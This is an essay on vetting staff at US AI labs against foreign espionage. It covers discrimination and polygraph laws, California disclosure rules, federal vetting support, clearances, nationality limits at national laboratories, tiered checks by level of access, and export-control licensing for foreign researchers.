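The best reason for governments to get involved is that a lab bears the delays that security causes, while its country bears much of the loss if a rival state steals its work. War on the Rocks published an argument in 2025 that AI labs are more like private nuclear facilities than ordinary businesses. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls for Washington to treat the labs' security as its own responsibility. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes a national programme that would cover staff and buildings as well as hardware and software.

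US law limits how a private company can vet its staff by itself. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by national origin. A 1986 immigration law also stops most employers from preferring citizens over refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A lab can generally ask every candidate for a sensitive job about contacts with foreign governments and outside income, but asking only those born in China would risk a lawsuit. A 1988 law bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff.

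In California, where most of the leading labs are based, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the candidate request a copy of the report. According to Just Security, the former CIA officer Tom Lyons told the Senate that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. One proposal is for Congress to override the state's rules for a small number of sensitive jobs.

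The federal government could also do the checks. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies, and listed help with vetting as one option. The agencies could keep the secret information to themselves and give the lab only a recommendation. This would satisfy Lyons, but an innocent employee whose name resembles a suspect's might be taken off a project without ever learning why, which disclosure rules exist to prevent.

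Formal security clearances would exclude many more people. The US government normally grants them only to US citizens who need classified information, so a lab that required them would lose most of its foreign researchers. Clearances also don't guarantee loyalty, since Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes all held them while spying for foreign governments.

Some government laboratories already restrict access by nationality. MeriTalk reports that a US defence law bars citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the Energy Department's national security laboratories. AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026) lists a House bill, introduced in August, that would keep certain foreign nationals out of the national laboratories. Neither measure covers private AI companies, but supporters of nationality limits could cite them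 as precedents.

AI labs would find such limits harder to work under. Just Security cites a study in which 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Seventy-two percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions, though China is also trying to recruit leading researchers.

Just Security proposes matching the check to the person's access instead. Most employees would need only a basic check of immigration status and government watch lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would answer questions about regular travel, business ties and contacts with foreign officials. The few who could copy the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face something close to a government investigation, repeated over time. This would also reduce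 false alarms. A 5% error rate would flag about 250 innocent people in a company of 5,000, but only two or three among 50 people with access to the weights.

US export rules can require labs to treat researchers differently by citizenship. When a company shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The government exempts some technology for citizens of partner countries but has no comparable exemption for citizens of China. A lab may therefore need a licence to show a Chinese researcher material that a British colleague can read freely, and it must withhold the material while the application is pending.

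Graduated checks are best at finding ties that leave records, such as a second job or frequent travel. To find a relationship that exists only in private conversations, a lab would often need information that only intelligence agencies have. *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but that some executives complain the help is often one-sided.
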